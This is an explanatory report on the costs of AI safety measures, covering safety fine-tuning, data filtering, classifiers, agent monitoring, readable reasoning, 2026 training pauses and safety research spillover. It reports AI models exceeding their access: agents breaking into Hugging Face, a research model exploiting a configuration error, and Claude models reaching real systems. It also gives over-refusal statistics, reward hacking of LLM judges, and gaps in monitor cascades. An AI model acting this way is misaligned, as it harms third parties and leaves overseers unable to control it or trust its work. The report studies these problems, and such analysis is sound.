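Sun and colleagues combine several of these ideas in SAVeR², which trains reasoning models by reinforcement learning. They first show a model 100 examples of careful safety reasoning, then train it on a mixture of dangerous requests and ordinary problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for it. On dangerous requests, the model earns separate rewards for assessing the danger as it reasons, keeping harmful content out of both its reasoning and its answer, making the two agree, and offering something useful along with a refusal.

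Only some of the rewards that the paper calls verifiable actually are. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run a piece of code, but the safety rewards depend on another language model, GPT-4o, which judges the response against written guidelines. A model in training can learn to earn high rewards from such a judge without becoming safer.

SAVeR² also projects gradients, but only when they conflict. If the best safety step in the earlier example were (3, 2), SAVeR² would leave it alone, because it also helps mathematics. Orthogonal projection would remove the 2 anyway. Sun and colleagues prove that what remains of the tax is at most

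(L/2) × Σ η² × ‖d‖²

where the sum runs over all the training steps, d is the direction of each step before scaling by its size η, and L measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Small steps keep the limit low. But nobody knows L for a real model, so the formula doesn't give an actual number of points. It also covers only the kinds of reasoning that the training data represents.

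The table shows results for three versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. General ability is an average over mathematics, coding and knowledge tests. The paper reports an original safety average of 65.8 for the largest model, but the individual scores average 60.8.

| Model | Ability before | Ability after | Safety before | Safety after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.9 | 47.4 | 31.0 | 82.7 |
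| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.3 | 73.8 | 60.8 | 94.3 |

On average the tax is close to zero, and for two of the models it is slightly negative. That fits the paper's claim to have effectively eliminated it, but scores on some individual tests fell. The 7-billion-parameter model lost six points on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and the 14-billion-parameter model lost three on a test of general knowledge. The 7-billion model's safety scores also match those of a version with an over-refusal rate of 48 percent, up from 5 percent before training. A gentler version had an over-refusal rate of 22 percent but scored about three points lower on safety.

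It is hard to tell which part of SAVeR² best preserves performance. Without the projection, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower in mathematics and 1.2 lower in coding. Without the ordinary problems in the training mixture, it scored 2.5 points lower in mathematics and 3.6 lower in coding. Mixed training data, the remedy OpenAI used in 2022, seems to matter at least as much as the projection.

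Sun and colleagues also used 1,024 processors to apply the method to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and is the largest model in any of these experiments. The share of safe answers rose from 94.6 to 98.8 percent, and the model's score for safety within its reasoning rose from 38 to 73. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3. The result is encouraging, but one knowledge test is weak evidence of how the method affected the model's mathematics or programming.

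### Changing what a model reads first

All of these methods try to repair a finished model without damaging it, but developers can also act earlier, during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* tests the idea that models learn how an AI behaves partly from text about AI. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1 percent of the training text consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well.

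The researchers measured alignment with 4,174 questions that each offered a good and a bad course of action. The ordinary model chose the bad action on 45 percent of the questions that had matching training documents, while the new model did so on 9 percent. The rate also fell from 40 to 6 percent on questions with no matching documents, so the new model had learned more than a list of answers. Removing all text about AI from the training data was less effective, with the model still choosing the bad action on 31 percent of the first group of questions.

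Most of the benefit remained after both models went through the same instruction and safety training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34 percent of the time and the new model 9 percent.

The average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49 to 45 percent. Most of the loss came from two tests, school science and everyday physical reasoning, which fell by 11 points each. Adding the documents only in the last tenth or last hundredth of pretraining cut the average loss from four points to about two, though knowledge scores dropped by six points. Adding them in the last hundredth was nearly as good for alignment as including them throughout. Without the special prompt, the model trained that way chose the bad action 15 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the model that had read such documents throughout.

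The paper calls this tax minimal, but that understates a loss of up to four points. The loss is larger than the one left by gradient projection, although the two methods address different faults and researchers tested them on different models. The true loss could be smaller or larger, because each training run took about 20,000 processor-hours and the researchers could not repeat the runs to see how much the scores vary by chance. A small model's choice between two written options also shows only what it predicts an AI would do, which may differ from how a capable AI acts.

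Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text that could help someone make a biological weapon and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, which removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4 percent in the final stage. To keep the amount of training equal, they trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice.

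Models trained on the filtered data showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, based on 53 of the 57 topics in MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading. A few hundred steps of further training can normally undo the safeguards on a freely downloadable model, but these models resisted 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text.

The loss in performance mainly affects people with a legitimate use for the missing knowledge. The word list was imprecise, and a second program that read the documents it flagged from the final stage judged almost half of them acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give trusted users access to a database of the removed material, because filtered models can still use information that appears in the prompt. That ability is also the method's main weakness, because anyone who has the missing information can show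 it to the model. None of the defences in the paper withstood further training combined with material in the prompt.

The second program used less than 1 percent as many calculations as the training. Filtering may take a larger share of computing resources in practice, since the complete run used 80 processors for a day and a half. That is about 2,900 processor-hours, or a seventh of the 20,000 that *Alignment Pretraining* gives for training a model of this size. The word search runs on ordinary processors, so a better-organised run could probably cut the time, and a developer can reuse the filtered text for later models.

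### From small open models to the frontier

The largest performance losses reported in this literature probably overstate what frontier developers lose. Safety training lowered the scores of reasoning models with about 7 billion parameters by anywhere from less than one point to 39 points, depending mostly on how carefully the researchers did it. Frontier developers can mix safety examples with ordinary tasks, test many settings and stop when ability begins to fall. DeepSeek's technical report, which Huang and colleagues quote, describes a late stage of training meant to make R1 more helpful and harmless while also refining its reasoning. Huang and colleagues simplified that process into two separate steps, and the separation may have caused much of the loss they measured. The automated researchers described earlier also found ways to fix faults in small models without clearly reducing their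 ability.

There is less reason to expect size alone to prevent safety training from lowering a model's performance. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, training on STAR-1 lowered scores by 2.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 4.0 at 7 billion and 4.7 at 14 billion. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* reported losses in instruction following of 5.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 3.3 at 3 billion and 7.0 at 7 billion. Neither series shows the improvement with size that experiments in 2021 and 2022 reported. All of these models are far smaller than today's leading ones, so the trend could still change.

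Researchers have also tested a narrow range of models. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), which tries to reduce the tax by choosing better training data, uses Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the same pair as the work on gradient projection. If those two models are unusually easy or hard to repair, several papers will share the same error. In a different setting, *Thomson* (2026) tested a method for changing how an existing model is aligned, which raised the score on its target by roughly 75 points at two model sizes. Average ability across 18 benchmarks stayed within one point of its starting value, and refusals of unsafe requests fell by 0.8 percentage points.

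Small performance losses on short tests could become large ones in real use. Frontier models now work on programming tasks that take people many hours, whereas in nearly all of these experiments the model is graded on one answer to one question. Suppose, as an invented example, that safety training lowers the chance of getting one step right from 99.9 to 99.8 percent. No benchmark in these papers would detect the change. But on a task of 500 steps, with no chance to correct mistakes, the success rate would fall from 61 to 37 percent. Real models can notice and fix many of their errors, so the effect would usually be smaller, but only tests on long tasks can measure it.

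The experiments cover safety just as narrowly. Most train models to refuse dangerous requests, which ten examples can largely achieve. Developers also want models to stay within their instructions and report their mistakes when working alone for hours. Teaching this may take much more training and affect ability differently. *Alignment Pretraining* comes closest to this aim, but its models were too small to work alone for that long.

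The most informative comparison is between a frontier model's helpful-only version and the version on sale. Outsiders can't run it because they don't have access to the helpful-only version, but a developer could test both on the same long tasks and publish the scores. Outsiders also lack information about data filtering. By 2025, several frontier developers had said they filter harmful material from pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked.

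## What safeguards, monitoring and pauses cost in use

Tests of a newly trained model miss much of the expense and disruption that safety measures cause once people use the model. A developer may run extra programs to screen conversations, pay for longer written reasoning so that monitors can check it, and stop work while staff repair a fault. Safeguards also hinder users when a model refuses a harmless request or a monitor halts a legitimate task.

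### Refusing harmless requests

Tests of over-refusal count how many harmless but dangerous-sounding requests a model declines. Researchers also need to test dangerous requests, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on over-refusal. Early tests mostly put alarming words into innocent questions, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Newer ones use tasks that professionals might give a model.

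In tests for *BioFirewall* (2026), three of Anthropic's models had to screen a mix of toxins and harmless biological sequences for hazards. The table shows how often each model refused the task outright.

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Sonnet 5 refused more than a third of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused about a sixth as many, yet it refused toxins almost as often as Sonnet 5 did, and that difference is within the margin of error. Most of Sonnet 5's extra refusals therefore added little or no caution. Haiku 4.5 never refused, but it also let every toxin through. Refusing even a toxin has a drawback in this task, because a model that won't examine a sequence hasn't screened it.

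Content moderation has a similar problem, since a moderator has to look at offensive material to remove it. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for this work, reports that OpenAI's open model GPT-oss 20B failed to respond to over 90 percent of the items. Most of these failures were empty answers, which *GMP* counts as refusals. Some of the empty answers could have had a technical cause, so the true refusal rate may be lower.

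Refusal rates in ordinary use are far lower, because few requests resemble those a model might refuse. If one request in 500 (an invented figure) involved sequences like those in *BioFirewall*, Sonnet 5's refusals would add less than 0.08 percentage points to its overall refusal rate. Most users would notice nothing, but a biologist could have a third of her requests refused.

### Screening what goes in and out

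Developers also screen conversations with classifiers, separate programs that label text as acceptable or harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one that checks what users write and another that checks the model's answers. Anthropic trained both on examples generated from a written list of what the model may and may not help with. An early prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power to be practical. The improved version increased the computing power needed to run Claude by 23.7 percent.

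That figure is an estimate for typical conversations. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), uses the average length of questions and answers in a sample of 1,000 real exchanges to calculate how much text each classifier would process and what that would cost. A long programming session could have a different overhead.

In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant.

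A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported a much cheaper system. The researchers first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together. This worked better but added 50 percent to computing costs. They then put a cheap check in front of it, so that the expensive classifier runs only on exchanges that look suspicious. The total overhead becomes

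overhead = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, f is the share of exchanges it passes on, and c₂ is the cost of the expensive check, with both costs measured against the cost of running the model. With c₂ at 50 percent, and invented values of 0.25 percent for c₁ and 2 percent for f, the overhead is 1.25 percent.

The first check adds little computation because it reuses calculations the model already made while writing its answer. Frequent false alarms are acceptable because an alarm leads to a closer check instead of a refusal. Anthropic puts the overhead of the final system at roughly 1 percent on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper, reports a fortyfold reduction in computation compared with the classifier that checks every exchange. That is consistent with Anthropic's figure, since a fortieth of that classifier's 50 percent overhead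 is 1.25 percent. Anthropic also found the new system harder to defeat than the old one, so the reduction didn't come from weaker protection.

Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests, or one in 2,000. Anthropic calls this an 87 percent drop from the original system. The comparison is rough because the original system's figure, 0.38 percentage points, came from a small sample on a different model and could easily have been due to chance.

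A false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent could still matter to someone running an AI agent on a long job. If the agent made 500 requests and each had an independent 0.05 percent chance of being refused, the chance of at least one interruption would be 22 percent. False alarms probably cluster around sensitive subjects, so most jobs would finish without interruption and a few would stop repeatedly.

When a classifier that uses little compute screens traffic first, the stronger classifier checks only what the first one flags, so it can't correct what the first one misses (*Exstill*, 2026). OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, which examines text more slowly and carefully, also depends on smaller classifiers to choose its cases. OpenAI sometimes runs it asynchronously so that users don't have to wait, so a harmful answer can reach the user before the check is complete.

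### Monitoring what agents do

Checking an agent's actions takes more computing power than screening for a few dangerous subjects. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output, though this varies substantially between tasks.

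The system starts with detectors that use little computing power and inspect the model's internal activity at every token. Suspicious cases go to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions, its reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff from the safety, security and research teams are supposed to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The 20 percent estimate covers computing power, so staff time is an additional cost.

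Monitoring takes up less than 20 percent of OpenAI's total computing, because the company doesn't monitor everything this way. If the monitored work made up 30 percent of its computing, the overhead would be 6 percent of the total. In August OpenAI required the monitoring system for reinforcement learning (RL) training and for evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. For its new model Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

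Leike thought even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive in an ordinary market. OpenAI nevertheless extended monitoring to all tool use in Astra's public deployment, and *Exstill* notes that the company described the compute cost as significant. At least one developer was therefore willing to accept a noticeable running cost on a leading product. That cost may fall, as it did for Anthropic's classifiers, but monitors that follow hours of an agent's work have to process much more text.

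OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards may also slow, pause or stop users' legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but for companies that connect to the model through their own software, the task stops. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. It expected the launch safeguards to interfere with use more than it ultimately wants.

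### Paying for reasoning that people can read

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitors that read an agent's chain of thought were substantially more effective than those that read only its actions and final answers, in almost all of the settings studied. The paper defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated.

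A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. To measure the effect, OpenAI trained models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of a hundred. It trained them all with RL on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, then ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort. It compared how easy it was to monitor models with the same average score on three ability tests.

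A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match the score of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, but it needed more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computing power the monitorability tax.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large model costs 10 units per 1,000 tokens and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, while a small model costs 1 unit per 1,000 tokens but needs 15,000 tokens. Using the small model costs the developer 15 units instead of 10, a tax of 50 percent. But 15 units would also buy 1,500 tokens from the large model, which might then score higher than the small one. If the developer's computing budget is fixed, the tax is this difference in ability.

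OpenAI also uses the term in this second sense and describes the trade as "slightly reduced capabilities for far more monitorability". The size of the tax depends on which two models a developer compares and how long each one reasons. OpenAI's comparison leaves out waiting time, which could matter a lot to a customer if one model writes fifteen times as much as the other.

The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one departed from the trend. It also measured ability on tasks similar to those used in training. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that chance variation could distort some monitorability scores. In one test, monitorability had seemed to fall late in a training run, mostly because of cases in which the model wasn't misbehaving. Their corrected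 method excludes most such cases.

OpenAI also tried a way to get more reasoning for the monitor to read with less compute. After the model had answered, researchers asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything suspicious, and gave the monitor the reasoning behind its reply. This generally helped, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly at first, though OpenAI describes the results as preliminary. The developer generates the extra text only when an answer needs closer inspection.

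Keeping reasoning readable can also limit how a company trains its models. Guan and colleagues explain that OpenAI tries to avoid putting strong training pressure directly on the chain of thought, because it could make the reasoning less informative. If that pressure would have produced shorter or better reasoning, the lost improvement is also part of the alignment tax.

### Building a model to be inspected

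Trying to make a model's internal workings simple enough to understand carries a much larger tax. In an ordinary model, each neuron is connected to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models to write Python code while removing most of these connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained.

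For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. The remaining parts, which they call a circuit, were about one-sixteenth the size of the equivalent circuit in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. The circuit that determines whether to end a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark has only 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Understanding a circuit can reveal faults that ordinary testing might miss. One circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the brackets wrongly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

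These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run, which is a tax of 9,900 to 99,900 percent. Even the low end is close to the 10,000 percent tax that roughly doubled a developer's costs in the earlier example of AI systems doing alignment research.

Training sparse models takes extra computing power partly because it calculates updates for all the weights, including those it then sets to zero. Many neurons also end up doing nothing. Gao and colleagues think the method could be made considerably more efficient, but they expect sparse models never to come close to the efficiency of ordinary ones and consider it infeasible to build a frontier model this way. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still found that the method needs substantially more computing power, and noted that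 the models are hard to keep understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

In addition to the computing, people have to interpret the circuits. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of the three they studied closely, all of which performed very simple tasks.

A developer could avoid most of the extra cost by applying the method to only part of a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes extracting sparse circuits from existing models, which are cheaper to run than sparse ones, or finding more efficient ways to train for interpretability. Gao and colleagues suggest linking a sparse model to an ordinary one and training it only on an important set of tasks, such as those involving deception. They used such links to change an ordinary model's behaviour on two simple coding tasks, but this is still far from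 detecting deception in a frontier model.

### The time that developers gave up in 2026

Safety measures delayed developers' work in 2026, as well as using computing power. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found signs that Astra might have reached OpenAI's Critical level of cybersecurity capability, at which a model can attack well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It paused its largest planned RL run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

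OpenAI had another failure in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October after strengthening its defences.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing, and a fourth reported by the UK AI Security Institute. After these failures, Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. OODA Loop reports that some remained closed until staff could review them or update the monitoring.

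| Work paused | Length of pause |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI: RL training on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models after the September incident | Less than a month |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, with some still paused at the end of August |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Still paused at the end of August |

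These periods overlap and cover different kinds of work, so adding them up would not give the total delay for either company. OpenAI continued smaller training runs during its summer pause, and Anthropic soon resumed its internal tests.

Anthropic also diverted staff, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work starting in April. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company assigned pretraining researchers to security and safeguard work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Gizmodo quotes Anthropic as saying that, where necessary, the effort took priority over other work, "including research".

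If each of those engineers cost $500,000 a year, an invented figure, five months of their time would cost about $31 million. The opportunity cost, the value of the products and features they would otherwise have built, could be much higher. It could also be lower, since better reliability helps sell a product and security protects the business as well as the public.

### Lost revenue and lost ground

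Outsiders can't calculate how much revenue these pauses cost. OpenAI says its stricter security has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it doesn't say how much money this involved. It also confirms that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the release date was unclear when the company announced the pause, so there is no public date to measure the delay from.

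A two-week training pause delays a release by two weeks only if training was holding it up. OpenAI was also strengthening Astra's protections against misuse, which might have taken just as long. Some of the larger RL runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, so any delay from those would affect later products. OpenAI could also have used the computing power for smaller experiments, safety work or serving customers during the pause.

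The loss from a delay depends on whether the delay shortens the period in which a model earns extra revenue or only postpones it. Suppose a new model would add $50 million a week to revenue but arrives three weeks late. If a rival's next release would end the model's advantage on the same date either way, the developer loses $150 million in revenue. If the model instead sells for just as long but three weeks later, the developer eventually receives the $150 million and loses mainly the return it could have earned on the money in the meantime. Shelving a model can cost more, because the developer has already paid for the training and may never sell the result, though it can reuse some of the work.

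How far a pause sets a company back relative to its competitors is just as hard to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work over the summer, so neither necessarily fell behind the other, although companies that didn't pause may have gained on both. METR found that the rise in Anthropic's benchmark scores accelerated, so the precautions didn't stop progress, but the scores might have risen even faster without them.

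### The cost of the incidents

The best public estimate of what the Hugging Face incident cost OpenAI covers only the computing power used to investigate it. Experts told Fortune (2026) that this probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a range Fortune could not confirm. The estimate leaves out staff time, losses at Hugging Face and any harm to OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI's wider review of its agents' activity has also led it to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity.

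OpenAI paused training largely because of the incident, so much of the cost of that pause is also a cost of the incident. Some of the security work would probably have been necessary anyway, given Astra's abilities. Comparing those few million dollars with the entire cost of the pauses would therefore misleadingly suggest that the precautions cost more than the problem.

OpenAI believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards it already used on its public products would have prevented the break-in. It had not applied its monitoring to every training run and evaluation in which models used tools. If monitoring adds 20 percent to the cost of inference, the estimated cost of the investigation would have paid to monitor $20 million to $75 million worth of inference.

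Since nobody knows in advance which run will go wrong, a developer has to monitor many harmless runs to catch a dangerous one. If it spends $1 billion a year on inference that needs monitoring (another invented figure), the overhead is $200 million. Monitoring that prevents one such incident a year then pays for itself if the incident would have cost more than $200 million. The investigation alone would cost far less than that, but a month of delayed revenue from a leading model might exceed it. A company that counts only its own losses will still spend too little on monitoring, because the organisations its agents break into bear some of the damage.

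## Safety research that also advances capabilities

Some alignment research speeds up AI developers, unlike safeguards and pauses, which slow them down. A model that follows instructions better is also easier to sell, and the revenue helps pay for more capable models. This by-product is called spillover. It can bring dangerous systems closer, so a project that would make AI safer at any given date may still raise the risk by leaving people less time to prepare.

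### The order in which technologies arrive

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because a ban would have to hold everywhere. But people can influence how fast different technologies develop, and sometimes which arrives first. He proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. He called this differential technological development. In biotechnology, it would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

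In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg imagines a history in which people invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages. Both technologies would still exist today, but the New World would have escaped massive epidemics. Sandberg also looks at past attempts to ban technologies. Bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. Advanced AI needs large data centres, but many people want it, and several governments and companies make the decisions.

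*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) recommends considering risky technologies together with technologies that could make them less dangerous. These include defences, substitutes and safety technologies. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does for a coal power station. Alignment research is a safety technology in this sense.

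The main objection is that nobody can reliably predict what a technology will do. Sandberg points to the Collingridge dilemma, in which people are rarely aware of a technology at the stage when they could influence it most. Sandbrink and colleagues accept that their approach depends on foreseeing a technology's effects and changing its timing, and they find both "sometimes viable". They kept that conclusion in the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

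Even people who accept the principle can disagree about which technologies to speed up. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because it could reduce other risks, such as those from nanotechnology. Someone more worried about misaligned AI could use the same principle to argue for delaying superintelligence. A safety technology may also depend on the dangerous one. For example, researchers couldn't test ways to align language models before language models existed.

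### When spillover outweighs the benefit

A project with spillover lowers the catastrophe probability if

c > m × b

Here the project would cut the probability by c percentage points if the launch date stayed the same. The spillover brings the launch forward by m months, and each month of preparation would have cut the probability by b points.

Suppose a project cuts the probability by 0.5 points and each month of preparation cuts it by 0.3 points. If the spillover brings the launch forward by one month, the project still lowers the probability by 0.2 points. If it brings the launch forward by two months, the lost preparation adds 0.6 points, so the project raises the probability by 0.1 points. The two effects cancel out at 1.7 months, or about seven weeks.

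The rule leaves out the people alive today whom an earlier success would save. With them included, the break-even cut for a year of delay was about 0.76 points, or 0.06 points a month, so launching two months sooner is worth about 0.13 points. That is just enough to make the two-month project worthwhile on the person-affecting view. The correction is negligible on the impersonal view.

The value of a month of research also depends on when the project takes it away. Under Bostrom's assumptions, with a 20 percent risk today and AGI five years away, a month of research before AGI is ready lowers the risk by less than 0.07 percentage points. The project could bring AGI forward by more than seven months before the added risk cancelled its benefit. But in the first few months after AGI is ready, each month of work lowers the risk by about 1.3 points. If the spillover helped rivals catch up and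 forced the leading developer to end its pause 12 days early, the lost time alone would cancel the project's benefit.

### The dispute over human feedback

RLHF is the most disputed example. Christiano worked on it at OpenAI as a step towards supervising AI systems whose actions people struggle to judge. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

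Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers need a working basic method before they can study how it fails, and that more ambitious proposals build on this method, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge. He thought RLHF had done little to speed up capabilities, because developers could get nearly the same results by training models to imitate good answers, and because someone else would have developed RLHF anyway. His "wild guess" was that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

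He also expected that holding RLHF back would mostly postpone progress, because people would underestimate their models for longer and then invest more abruptly when they found out what the models could do. This is the overhang argument again. It implies that withholding a useful method long enough to slow progress by a month now may delay AGI by less than a month.

A critic in the discussion replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic thought ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Others answered that OpenAI had improved the underlying model since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was popular because it was free and easy to use.

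The closest thing to a test of reinforcement learning's effect is a comparison of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI used reinforcement learning only on text-davinci-003, and one participant had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. However, OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on answers that people had rated highly, so it already benefited from human feedback. The two models may also have had different pretraining data.

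The critic also cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as an example of what happens without RLHF, and considered it too badly behaved to be commercially viable. The claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was an outsider's guess, but if it was correct, Sydney would be strong evidence that RLHF mattered commercially.

The two sides disagreed less about the size of the effect than their arguments suggest. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2 to 5 percent of it. A respondent estimated that an increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic thought this money would speed up AGI perhaps three to five times as much as the same amount of other AI investment, which would raise the estimate from one or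 two weeks to between three and ten.

If a month of preparation lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.3 points, losing one to four weeks raises it by about 0.07 to 0.28 points, and losing three to ten weeks raises it by about 0.2 to 0.7. These figures are probably too high because they attribute the whole effect of ChatGPT to RLHF. The rule also requires an estimate of how much RLHF lowered the probability of catastrophe. Without one, we can't tell from the size of the spillover whether the research was worth doing.

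Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers' work made no difference, and if not, it did harm by advancing capabilities. The reply was that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

Suppose AGI is ten years away and a new technique makes capabilities research 5 percent faster. If nobody else would have found the technique, it brings AGI forward by nearly six months, a loss of 1.7 points. If others would have found it a year later, it brings AGI forward by only 17 days, a loss of 0.17 points. The safety benefit also shrinks, because the technique would have been available by the time AGI arrived anyway, and the researchers contribute only what people learn from having it a year longer. In either case, the research could be good or bad on balance.

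### How closely safety tests follow general ability

To avoid funding capabilities by accident, a funder has to recognise when a safety result is really a gain in general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks can tell the two apart. The paper uses the term for presenting improvements in capabilities as progress on safety.

The researchers began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They rescaled the tests to have the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between models. A model's capability score is its weighted total. Among the examples they list, scores range from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

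Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, scoring every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 percent means they are exactly reversed. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40 percent as low.

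| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
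| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks they studied tracked general ability closely, so a developer could raise its scores on them by training a larger model. GPQA, which its creators intended partly for research on supervising superhuman systems, had a 77.7 percent correlation with general ability. Huang and colleagues used GPQA to measure how much reasoning ability models lost in safety training.

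How researchers calculate a score can also determine whether it tracks ability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time, while another is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores, a common measure on which lower is better, are 0.09 and 0.24 because the measure also improves with accuracy. Among the language models Ren and colleagues studied, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure of calibration alone.

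A high correlation means that more capable models tend to score better. That could happen even if a particular safety project improved truthfulness without changing anything else, so the correlation doesn't show that the project advanced capabilities. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety well. A list of random numbers would also have a low correlation with ability.

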